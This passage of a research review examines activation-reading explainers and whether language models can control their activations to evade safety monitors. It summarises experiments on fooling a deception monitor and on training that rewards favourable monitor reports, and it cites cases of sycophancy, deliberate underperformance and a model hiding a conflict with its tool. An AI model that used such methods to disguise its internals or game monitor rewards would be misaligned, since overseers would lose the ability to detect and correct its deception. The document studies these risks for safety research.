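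Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples so that the model couldn't learn from them what a high score meant. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received only a score after each. In some sessions the score was 100p, rounded down, where p is a probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is positive. In others it was 100 minus that number, and in the rest it was random. A model that could control its activations would raise p in the first kind of session and lower it in the second. With a probe on the middle layer, p rose in all three kinds of session. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

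*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciled the two studies. A writer model composed sentences, and the score came from a subject model's activations on those sentences. The writer and the subject could be the same model. If a model has special access to its own activations, it should be able to move its own score further than another equally competent model can.

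After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so at least part of their success came from learning which sentences scored well.

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and told the subject either to raise or to lower its score. To remove drift that had nothing to do with the feedback, they compared each session with others that displayed random scores, and measured

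control = change when told to raise the score − change when told to lower it

After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest effect, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B 0.4, while the remaining seven models were within 0.2 points of zero. So a few models have very slight control that doesn't depend on choosing their words.

The same researchers also used six safety monitors, including one for deception, on sentences that the monitors flag. No model learned to lower a monitor's score. Qwen3.5-27B had a control effect of about one point, but only because it raised the score more when told to raise it. Letting models reason in writing first didn't produce lasting control.

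In some sessions, Baldelli and colleagues told the model which concept the monitor detects and what a high score means. This information didn't help, and it made performance against the monitors worse. If the risk argument is right, reading activations would give a model this kind of knowledge, and the knowledge should help. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out that more capable ones would do better. Still, the test was unusually easy in one respect, because a deployed model wouldn't normally receive a monitor's score after every sentence.

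### Thinking about aquariums

Models do much better when someone names a concept and asks them to think about it. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured the cosine similarity between the models' activations and the word's vector, which is how closely the two point in the same direction. The similarity was higher when he told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to, but even in the second case it was often above its normal level. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had similar effects.

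The basic control result held for every Claude model Lindsey tested, regardless of capability, while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best at detecting injected thoughts. If control depended on introspection, we would expect the models that are better at introspection to be noticeably better at control too. Lindsey's comparison is too coarse to settle whether control depends on introspection, but it doesn't support that claim.

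Kowalski and colleagues extended the experiment to 25 open models with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. They compared the strength of a concept with and without an instruction:

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

At the layer where the effect was largest, telling Llama-3.1-8B to think about a concept raised the concept's strength by about 14 standard deviations. Telling the model not to think about the concept lowered its strength by less than half a standard deviation. Most models could also set a concept's strength on a scale from 1 to 4 and had some control over where in the sentence it appeared, but none could confine it to a chosen layer.

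The researchers combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and fairly old, scored highest at 0.538. Size made no clear difference, and within most families the newer models seemed to score lower. Qwen3.6-27B came third from last, although it was one of the three models that showed control in the experiments by Baldelli and colleagues. So "activation control" may cover several skills, and a model can have one without the others.

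When a model was told not to think about a concept, four kinds of monitor, including Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders, mostly failed to find it. But the concept was usually no stronger than if nobody had mentioned it. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without thinking of bread, so a monitor that finds no bread may be right. A deceptive model, by contrast, would have to keep using the thought it was hiding. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts were simple and harmless, and that anyone reading the prompts would have seen the instruction.

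### Control before and after training

None of these experiments trained a model to read activations, so they can't show whether such training improves control. Kowalski and colleagues measured control in two Olmo models at different stages of ordinary training, none of which aimed to teach it. The score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training, about 0.38 at the end of pre-training, and about 0.4 after the models had learned to follow instructions.

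Thompson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learning to read activations leads to control, using Gemma 3 27B. They made concept vectors from 400 nouns, with 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for the final test. They used these vectors to train two rank-64 LoRA adapters. One learned to detect whether the researchers had injected a concept, and the other also learned to identify the concept.

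They also tried to remove the weaknesses they saw in Lindsey's design. They injected the vectors at their natural size, at layer 42 of 62, and only into the prompt, not the model's answer. Because training changes the model's representations, they recalculated the vectors every 50 steps.

Neither adapter made any errors in detecting injections of nouns that were not used in training. The adapter trained to name concepts got 84.6% of the nouns right, and some of its mistakes were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". The base model named none, and the adapter trained only on detection named 2.6%, so even these two closely related skills were largely separate.

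To measure control, Thompson and colleagues had each version of the model copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a noun. For a noun with vector v, they calculated

control = average over tokens of [cos(h_think, v) − cos(h_don't, v)]

where h_think and h_don't are the activations under the two instructions. Control was slightly better after detection training (p = 0.12) and slightly worse after training in naming concepts (p = 0.06). Neither change was statistically significant, and the skill that involved more reading went with less control.

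Thompson and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training improves control. This is slightly stronger than the data support, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and they tested only one model, one sentence and one layer. Their measure also combines raising a concept with lowering it. Evading a monitor would mostly require lowering, and an improvement in lowering alone might be hard to detect.

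The training was also brief. The detection adapters stopped improving in less than one pass through the data, whereas an Activation Oracle is trained on about a million examples. Detecting a foreign vector may only require noticing that something is abnormal, while an explainer has to describe ordinary activations. Thompson and colleagues suspect something similar. There was no sign that training had helped in small trials where the model had to say whether an injected concept was living or non-living, or name its opposite.

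They also discuss a similar study by Rivera and Africa, who trained models with as few as 9 billion parameters. Those models reached over 90% accuracy at detecting injections and 78% at identifying them. The training seemed to work by turning many different injected vectors towards one shared direction that signals an injection, which again resembles an alarm. After training, the models were, if anything, easier to steer with injected vectors. If learning to read activations had given them more control, we would expect them to be harder to steer.

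A more informative experiment would train a model to describe its own ordinary activations, as an explainer does, and run the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues before and after the training. Nobody seems to have done this yet. Thompson and colleagues suggest the reverse experiment, which would train a model to control its activations and test whether its introspection improves. They think that in humans the need to control attention probably came first and introspection followed.

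Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning has produced models that can evade activation monitors they had never encountered. Models can therefore be trained directly to evade monitors, but this does not show that training a model to explain itself also teaches it to evade them.

### Which steps a separate explainer removes

When the explainer is a fine-tuned copy, the developer trains one set of weights to read activations and deploys another. Whatever the copy learns from this training, including any unintended ability to control activations, stays in the copy. Even if the copy learned to disguise its own activations, the monitor would still be reading those of the deployed model. A cross-model explainer, or a frozen model with a small trained map in front of it, gives the same protection.

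A removable adapter gives this protection only when it is detached. While an auditor has an introspection adapter attached, for instance, the combined model has been trained to describe itself, and any side effects of that training would be present in whatever else it does. The result from Thompson and colleagues is mildly reassuring because they measured control with the adapters attached.

The whole argument applies if a developer trains the deployed model itself to read activations, though the evidence that learning to read them teaches a model to control them is weak. Fine-tuning a copy instead takes little extra work, so a developer can have reason to prefer it without believing the risk is likely.

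Separation does not reduce the control a model already has over its activations. Models can activate their internal representation of a named concept when asked, and this ability grew during ordinary training in the only two model lines where anyone has tracked it. Separation also doesn't change a model's goals. In all these experiments, someone asked the model to change its activations or rewarded it for doing so, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would do this for its own reasons, which would first require it to suspect that a monitor existed.

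The deployed model may also learn what monitors tend to find if the explainer's reports end up in its prompts or training data. Current models seem unable to make much use of this knowledge in a single conversation, judging by the sessions in which Baldelli and colleagues described the monitor to them. Using the reports as a training signal is more dangerous, because training can change the weights that produce the activations.

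Choosing where to read activations may help under any of these designs. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that monitors should use directions that models control poorly. Kowalski and colleagues found that control is concentrated in the deeper half of the network, and suggest reading outside that half. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since later layers gave better results when Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on text-based games.

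## Whether a distinct explainer reads the activations or guesses

Keeping the explainer separate protects the deployed model, but it doesn't guarantee that the explainer's answers come from the activations. The explainer is a capable language model and can often reach a correct answer without them. An auditor who mistakes such an answer for a reading of the target's reasoning may have learned only what the transcript already showed.

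### Right answers without reading

An activation holds a lot of information about nearby words, so an explainer can recover those words and infer its answer from them, as anyone with the transcript could. This is called *text inversion*. Suppose a model mentions modular arithmetic just before correcting itself, and the explainer reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. The explainer may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered the phrase and guessed the rest. Activation Oracles are prone to text inversion because most of their training rewards recovering nearby tokens.

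An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge. If an activation contains little more than the name of a historical event, the explainer can describe the event from memory, and the description looks like something the target was processing. This risk is greatest for a fine-tuned copy of the target, because it has the same knowledge as the target. Its report that the target has learned some fact may well be true, even if the activation contained no trace of that fact.

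Researchers can test for text inversion by putting the same question to a model that has the text but no activations. To test for prior knowledge, they use a *no-activation control*, in which the explainer answers with nothing inserted. The useful quantity is

contribution of the activation = score with it − score without it

In the patching task by Li and colleagues, reading the vector added only about four points to the Qwen copy's accuracy. If the vector adds nothing to accuracy, the test can't show whether the explainer read it, and the activation may still contain the information.

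### What the released oracles missed

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike the oracles' training data. The oracles scored at or near chance on the three tasks where recovering the nearby text couldn't help.

One experiment used 25 puzzles, each with a complete and an incomplete version. The complete version might say that a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the incomplete one might give only its floor area. The researchers had Qwen work through both and picked out 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either. A fragment's tokens were the same in both versions, but the activations differed because attention had brought in information from different problems. The oracle gave the same verdict on both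 versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported a gap in 59% of the cases where there was none.

This test is hard and perhaps unfair. If Qwen hadn't detected that the problem was incomplete, its activations may have contained nothing for the oracle to find.

The arithmetic task is less open to that objection. Qwen had to answer without writing out any working, and the oracle had to predict the answer from activations on the prompt. The oracle kept predicting 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

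The last of the three tasks was to detect sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues found moral dilemmas on which Qwen changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these responses from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning it ranked a sycophantic response above an ordinary one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data. The test had only 20 prompts, so none of these figures is precise.

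The oracles did better at explaining why a model *backtracks*, or abandons a line of reasoning and starts again. The researchers inserted activations from a few tokens around the turning point, such as a full stop and "Wait". About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. A language model given only the probed tokens got none of 181 answers right, and it got 51 right when also given the user's prompt.

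The researchers then edited the reasoning before the turning point so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, and kept the probed tokens the same. In one example, Qwen originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the probed tokens. Across 15 edited examples, every correct update repeated a keyword from that position, so the oracle could have produced each one by recovering nearby text from the activations. This doesn't prove text inversion, since the keyword may also have been the real reason for backtracking.

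The clearest case of prior knowledge came from topics that Chinese models avoid. Jakkli and colleagues asked Qwen about the Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, then asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding anything. The oracle could always tell these topics from harmless ones. However, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and gave more detail on the Uyghur and Falun Gong prompts. The oracle revealed censored information more readily with no activations inserted. The facts were already in its weights, and its training on questions about hidden information had apparently weakened Qwen's tendency to refuse.

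In some narrower tests, the oracles did extract information from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for pirates to Qwen's activations, and the oracle detected it even when it was too weak to change the text in a way another language model could notice. The oracle also picked the correct kind of backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that had only the tokens, but the test had just 15 questions. It also predicted neighbouring tokens better than a text-only model, as its training would suggest.

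Vague answers may be as much of a problem for an auditor as wrong ones. On a varied set of reasoning problems, a language model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is considering its approach" can hardly be wrong, so it adds nothing to an audit.

### Better training data

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes *Activation Oracles*' lead author and one of the critics, Neel Nanda. It largely accepts the criticisms and attributes much of the trouble to the training data. Questions in the LatentQA dataset ask about prompt details that may be hard to recover from the activations, so training on them teaches the oracle to guess. The questions are also about text that another model wrote, so they reveal little about the target's own reasoning.

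Bauer and colleagues built a replacement from the target's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be one that the text of the first part doesn't answer but the activations on it plausibly could. For instance, if the target has already settled on its next step without writing it down, the oracle can learn to report that step.

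They also made three smaller changes. They trained the oracle to predict tokens on the target's own output instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and inserted those activations at twice the usual strength. To measure the results, they assembled AObench, a set of tests that includes versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435. A combined score for avoiding false answers rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

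Bauer and colleagues report marginal gains in capability and substantial gains in ease of use. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, such as detecting a particular property of the reasoning. These oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so an auditor who already knows what to look for may as well use a probe.

Some of their findings concern how researchers should test an oracle. On a backtracking task, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it outperformed Qwen3-8B reading the full text. Jakkli and colleagues had inserted only a few activations, which probably explains part of their result.

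The reply is less convincing on sycophancy. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which left the original oracle with an accuracy of 0.50. When Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it favored "Yes" or "No", its AUC was 0.83, and they conclude that the earlier near-chance result was mostly due to calibration. But Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, of 0.60. If they computed it from yes-or-no answers alone, the bias towards "No" could still explain the low score. Otherwise the two results conflict, and the small sample in the earlier test makes it hard to say which is closer to the truth.

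A footnote in the reply describes a stricter control than any of these. Bauer and colleagues trained a twin of the oracle on the same task, but gave it the text up to the relevant point instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some information, or for auditing a different model. As a monitor, it would have no advantage over a trained model that reads the transcript. The activations could still be informative, since the twin can compute much the same ones as it reads, but there would be little point in extracting them for monitoring.

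Asking the same question several times can reduce false answers. When Bauer and colleagues looked for the secret word in the Taboo models, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accepting only words that came up in at least eight of ten attempts raised this to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. An oracle can also repeat the same wrong answer, as it did with 10 and 12, so agreement is more reliable on some tasks than on others.

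### Confabulation

Natural language autoencoders receive no question, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an advantage. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can simply give the plausible answer. If an autoencoder mentions Russian unprompted, the idea at least didn't come from the auditor. The researchers also trained an oracle from their autoencoder. When they asked it why a model had deliberately underperformed on a request about bypassing electronic locks, it made up a theory about memorable brand names.

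Autoencoders also produce *confabulations*, specific claims that are false but often fit the general theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the autoencoder's claims about the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly close to the subject.

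Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several of these tokens were more likely to be true, so they advise reading descriptions for recurring themes. This resembles the voting method for oracles, but it uses neighbouring activations instead of repeated attempts. It has the same weakness, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and could lead the autoencoder to the same mistake.

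The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models when training rewarded only the reconstruction of a single activation. Many activations can fit the same description, so in the paper's method the reconstructor learns to model the whole range. This slowed the growth in false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

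Researchers can also train against false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward an autoencoder for claims that matched the text and penalise it for claims that didn't. A short round of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions had become vague. A description such as "Academic event or presentation announcement" is less likely to be wrong than one that names a university, but it is also less useful.

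All these checks rely on the text, so they cover only claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model believed or intended, and the error rate for claims about that may be higher or lower.

Text inversion is a danger for autoencoders too, because quoting the text helps to rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its longest verbatim quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the text of those 12 tokens explained 64% of the variance in the activations, while reconstruction from the autoencoder's descriptions explained about 80%. A description can therefore get a high reconstruction score even if it is mostly quotation.

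But the descriptions contain some information about the text that the target model can't output when prompted. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B predict a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, given either the document or an autoencoder's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations on it. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The information must have come from the document, and Opus 4.8 could extract much more of it by reading the document directly. Still, the autoencoder seems to have extracted information that Qwen represented but couldn't output when prompted. A copy of Qwen trained to write similar descriptions from the text alone would be a fairer comparison, since some of the improvement may come from training on writing descriptions.

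### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is no evidence that a description is a correct explanation. In their example, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the activation, while the part about softening bad news *characterises* it by saying what it does.

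The score measures how close the reconstructor gets to the right vector, so an explanation's truth matters only through its effect on that distance. The identifying part of the explanation may be enough to get close. If so, deleting the other part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction away from the right vector.

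Šekrst and Geld contrast this with testing by intervention. In earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer probably would not have changed to "Sacramento".

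Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them independently. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available in the cases where the explainer matters most. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test, or compare a suspected hidden goal with the real one. Steering and more realistic prompts show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could also represent how artificial the prompt looks.

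The point about the training objective is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede it. To test whether the reconstructor could detect falsehoods, they had deleted one claim at a time and measured the increase in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims that were close to the subject increased it more than deleting irrelevant ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims score higher because they are usually the closest. The results were also noisy, and every deleted claim was about the text.

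Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one publicly released autoencoder more directly. He scored a description by feeding it to the reconstructor and comparing the result with the real activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model change one claim in the correct description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept the cases where a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%; the standard error was 6.7 points).

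This fits the critique well, but with only 35 cases, the result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so the reconstructor may have a weak ability to detect such errors or none. Denamganaï also assumes that the autoencoder's own description is true. If a claim was already a confabulation before it was altered, both versions were false and there was no reason for either to win, which would push the result towards 50%. Like the other checks, the experiment covers only facts about the conversation.

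Bazzani and Mossing found that as their autoencoders trained longer, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a math problem. They suggest that this information may matter little for rebuilding the activation, so other content displaces it. This is roughly what Šekrst and Geld would predict.

Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterising part, since they allow earlier in the paper that such words can change the reconstruction. If a model apologises sincerely in one conversation and sarcastically in another, and its activations on "sorry" differ as a result, a description that gets the tone right should produce a better reconstruction. A true account of the model's purpose can therefore raise the score to the extent that the activation encodes that purpose, but a true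 account of what later layers do with the activation can't, because the reconstructor never has to predict that.

Autoencoders sometimes describe a model's processing correctly. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The descriptions alone did not establish this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed it by using a separate method to trace which features had influenced the answer.

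Šekrst and Geld propose a check that takes fewer resources, based on the kind of edit that changed the rhyme about the rabbit. If rewriting the characterising claim leaves the reconstruction the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the target with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. Even if it does, an edit from "reward" to "penalty" might work like a new instruction instead of altering a belief the model already had.

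### Instructions as a checkable case

Testing an explainer is easier when researchers know what it should find. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained an explainer to list all the instructions in a model's prompt from its activations while it wrote the response. The target is Qwen3.5-9B, and the explainer reuses its frozen weights with a LoRA adapter and a learned projection. It receives activations from the last 128 tokens of the response and never receives the prompt. Two measures describe the result:

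coverage = share of the true instructions that appear in the list

hallucination = share of the listed instructions that have no support

After ordinary training on correct lists, reinforcement learning rewards coverage and penalises hallucination and lists that are much too long or too short. Gressel and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B extract the "true" instructions from each prompt, and people who checked a sample of 180 found 176 correct.

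The test prompts included ordinary requests, requests with many constraints, goals the model was told to hide, and malicious instructions embedded in documents such as emails. The table gives coverage for all instructions and for the hidden or malicious instruction alone.

| Explainer | All instructions | Hidden goals | Malicious instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 76.7% | 84.4% | 67.6% |
| Activation Oracle, retrained for this target | 53.6% | 43.6% | 46.0% |
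| LatentQA decoder, retrained for this target | 44.2% | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only the response | 59.0% | 55.6% | 53.6% |

PRISM's hallucination rate was 2.0%. This is low partly because the judges accepted any instruction that the prompt or the response supported, so a reasonable guess from the response could pass.

A text-only comparison matters because GPT-5.5 (bottom row), which had no activations, recovered more instructions than either of the older explainers. It is a much stronger model, but an auditor could use it just as easily. PRISM clearly beat GPT-5.5, most of all on hidden goals, which may shape a response without being stated in it.

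Gressel and colleagues also tested where PRISM gets its information. They kept the response the same but blocked its attention to the prompt while collecting the activations. Coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8%, so a good part of what PRISM recovers comes from information that attention carries from the prompt. For ordinary requests, coverage fell only from 97.7% to 93.0%, because the response usually makes such a request obvious. For prompts with hidden goals, it fell by about half, from 64.6% to 32.8%. Blocking attention also produces activations unlike those in training, which may explain some of the drop.

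Prior knowledge is less of a problem here than with censored topics. The explainer could guess from its weights that a model should be polite, but not which product a particular email is meant to promote. PRISM is therefore good evidence that an explainer can read specific information from activations when it is trained to extract exactly that information.

However, PRISM mostly reads the content of the prompt. Gressel and colleagues wanted to find the instructions that steer a model's behaviour, but their labels record only what the prompt asked for. PRISM recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions in 1,500 harmful prompts, even though the target never complied with them. An auditor can therefore use PRISM to detect an instruction in the model's activations, but not to determine whether the model is following it. An auditor who has the prompt could also find the instruction by reading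 the prompt itself.

### Whether an unrelated explainer would help

An explainer from another developer shares less with the target, but that would do little to prevent text inversion. Any language model can recover nearby words once it has learned to read the target's activations, and the first training stage in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains the explainer to do this.

Whether a distinct explainer could answer from prior knowledge depends on the topic. Another model trained on the web would also know about Tiananmen Square, so the result on censored topics would probably be just as hard to interpret. But a distinct explainer wouldn't know what only the target had learned in fine-tuning, so if it mentioned the made-up paper from the auditing game, it could only have got that from the activations.

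A copy of the target made before the fine-tuning, like the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, has the same advantage. It lacks the target's new secrets but uses nearly the same activation format. Such a copy seems better than an unrelated model for an auditor worried about something the target learned late in training, but it doesn't help if the problem was already there when the copy was made.

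An unrelated explainer might also be less likely to share a target's tendency to withhold information. There is little evidence that an explainer copied from the target keeps this tendency, and the oracle that discussed censored topics more freely than Qwen is evidence against it. But Qwen's censorship is fairly shallow, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it. A copy of a deliberately deceptive model might keep a more durable tendency to withhold information.

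Despite these benefits, an unrelated explainer reads activations less accurately, especially when recovering exact details. To measure this tradeoff, researchers would test a copy and an unrelated model on the same activations, with and without the activation inserted, and compare how much the activation improves each model's score. The copy could score higher even if the unrelated model gained more from the activation. Li and colleagues come close to this comparison in their patching task, but they report the control without an activation only for copies. The oracles of Jakkli and Bauer and the PRISM explainers all start from the models they read, so their results don't provide this comparison either.

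## What changes when an explainer's reports are used as a training signal

In an audit, the explainer's reports can't alter the target, so keeping the two models' weights separate is enough to protect the target. But a developer may also use the reports in training, for example by rewarding the target whenever a report is favourable. The reports then influence the target's weights, even if the two models still share none.

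For example, a developer might ask an Activation Oracle after every response whether the model was trying to mislead the user, and give a reward if the answer is no. Training could make the model stop misleading users, but it could also change the model's activations so that the oracle answers no while the responses stay just as misleading, and the reward would be the same in both cases.

### How the score reaches the weights

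Let θ stand for the target's weights and y for a response. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = average over responses of [R(y) + λ · S(h)]

where R is the reward for doing the task, S is the explainer's score for the activations h, and λ sets how much that score counts. The explainer has its own frozen weights, and the formula is the same whether they came from a copy of the target or from another developer's model.

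If h comes from the model in training, it depends on θ, and the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) is the sum of two terms:

response term = average of [(R + λS) · ∇log P(y)]

activation term = λ · average of [∇S(h)]

P(y) is the probability that the target gives response y. The task reward affects the weights only through the response term, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The explainer's score affects them through both this term and the activation term, which can raise the score by changing the activations that go with a response without changing its wording.

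The activation term applies only if the developer computes gradients back through the explainer and into the target. Pan and colleagues' steering method does much the same thing without a task reward, adjusting the target's weights to make a chosen answer from the decoder more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits the activation term and treats the score as a plain number. This removes the direct pressure on activations, but a model that reasons in writing before answering could still learn to write reasoning that makes its later activations look harmless.

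A developer can also keep a frozen copy of the target from before training, run the copy on each response, and have the explainer read the copy's activations. Then h no longer depends on θ, so the activation term is zero.

| Activations the explainer reads | How its score reaches the target's weights |
|---|---|
| The target's, in an audit | It doesn't |
| The target's, with gradients through the explainer | Through the responses and directly through the activations |
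| The target's, as a plain score | Through the responses, including any written reasoning |
| A frozen copy's | Through the text of the responses only |

Giving the explainer's score more weight doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a coding test that it can pass only by cheating, and the explainer's score S is −1 when it detects cheating and 0 otherwise. With a weight of λ = 2, an honest failure earns 0, detected cheating earns −1, and undetected cheating earns 1. A larger λ lowers the reward for detected cheating, but undetected cheating still earns the most.

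If an explainer guesses from nearby text, its score depends partly on wording. Training could then improve the score by teaching the target model to avoid suspicious phrases, without any change in its reasoning.

### Training behaviour to match explanations

Li wants training to make a model's explanations match its behaviour and its behaviour match its explanations. She expects the second requirement to act as a regularizer, steering training towards some solutions over others. Parts of a neural network often encode one concept in one context and something completely different in another, which makes explanations of them unreliable. If training penalises a model for departing from a short description of itself, the model should come to rely on mechanisms that people can describe, and behave more predictably.

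Li hopes the same training will let users control a model by correcting its description of itself. She argues that a separate explainer can analyse a fixed model but can't directly change what it does. Pan and colleagues' decoder is a partial counterexample, since they use it to steer the target. Li also thinks a model trained for consistency might eventually monitor itself and catch a likely hallucination or an unsafe plan before it responds.

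Her proposal fits the same kind of objective, with a penalty in place of the explainer's score:

J(θ) = average of [R(y) − λ · mismatch(explanation, behaviour)]

Both the explanation and the behaviour come from θ, so training can reduce the mismatch by changing either one. The result depends largely on how the developer measures behaviour. If a diagnostic model generates the explanation that it ignores users' suggestions, researchers can delete the suggestion from the prompt and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the mismatch remains, regardless of the activations. This test takes extra computation and covers only the prompts that someone tries, but it doesn't depend on an explainer being right.

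But Li's definition of self-consistency also covers internal mechanisms, where the developer may have only an explainer's reading to compare with the model's account. The model could then make the two agree by changing the internals the explainer reads. Her proposal therefore includes a fairly safe version and a riskier one, and the riskier one seems necessary for the effect she wants most, which is to regularize the mechanisms themselves.

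Li suggests training only parameters that play no part in introspection, so that training doesn't break the mechanism that produces the explanations. A developer would first have to find out which parameters those are.

### Goodfire's experiment with a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used internal signals from probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes output a probability instead of a description, but the same question arises about what the training changes.

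Gemma first wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in these answers as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma is prompted separately to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

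During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. They never read the trained model's own activations, so a change in those activations can't earn reward unless it also changes the text. The model could still learn to write corrections that the probes wrongly accept, a risk with any system that grades text.

Hallucinations fell by 58% with the full setup, which includes the monitoring probes and a choice among 32 attempts at each correction. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma's hallucinations fell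 by roughly 30%.

The improvement seems real. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it wasn't just saying less. It also did about as well on standard benchmarks. But Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes could have affected both, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

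The method's appeal is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

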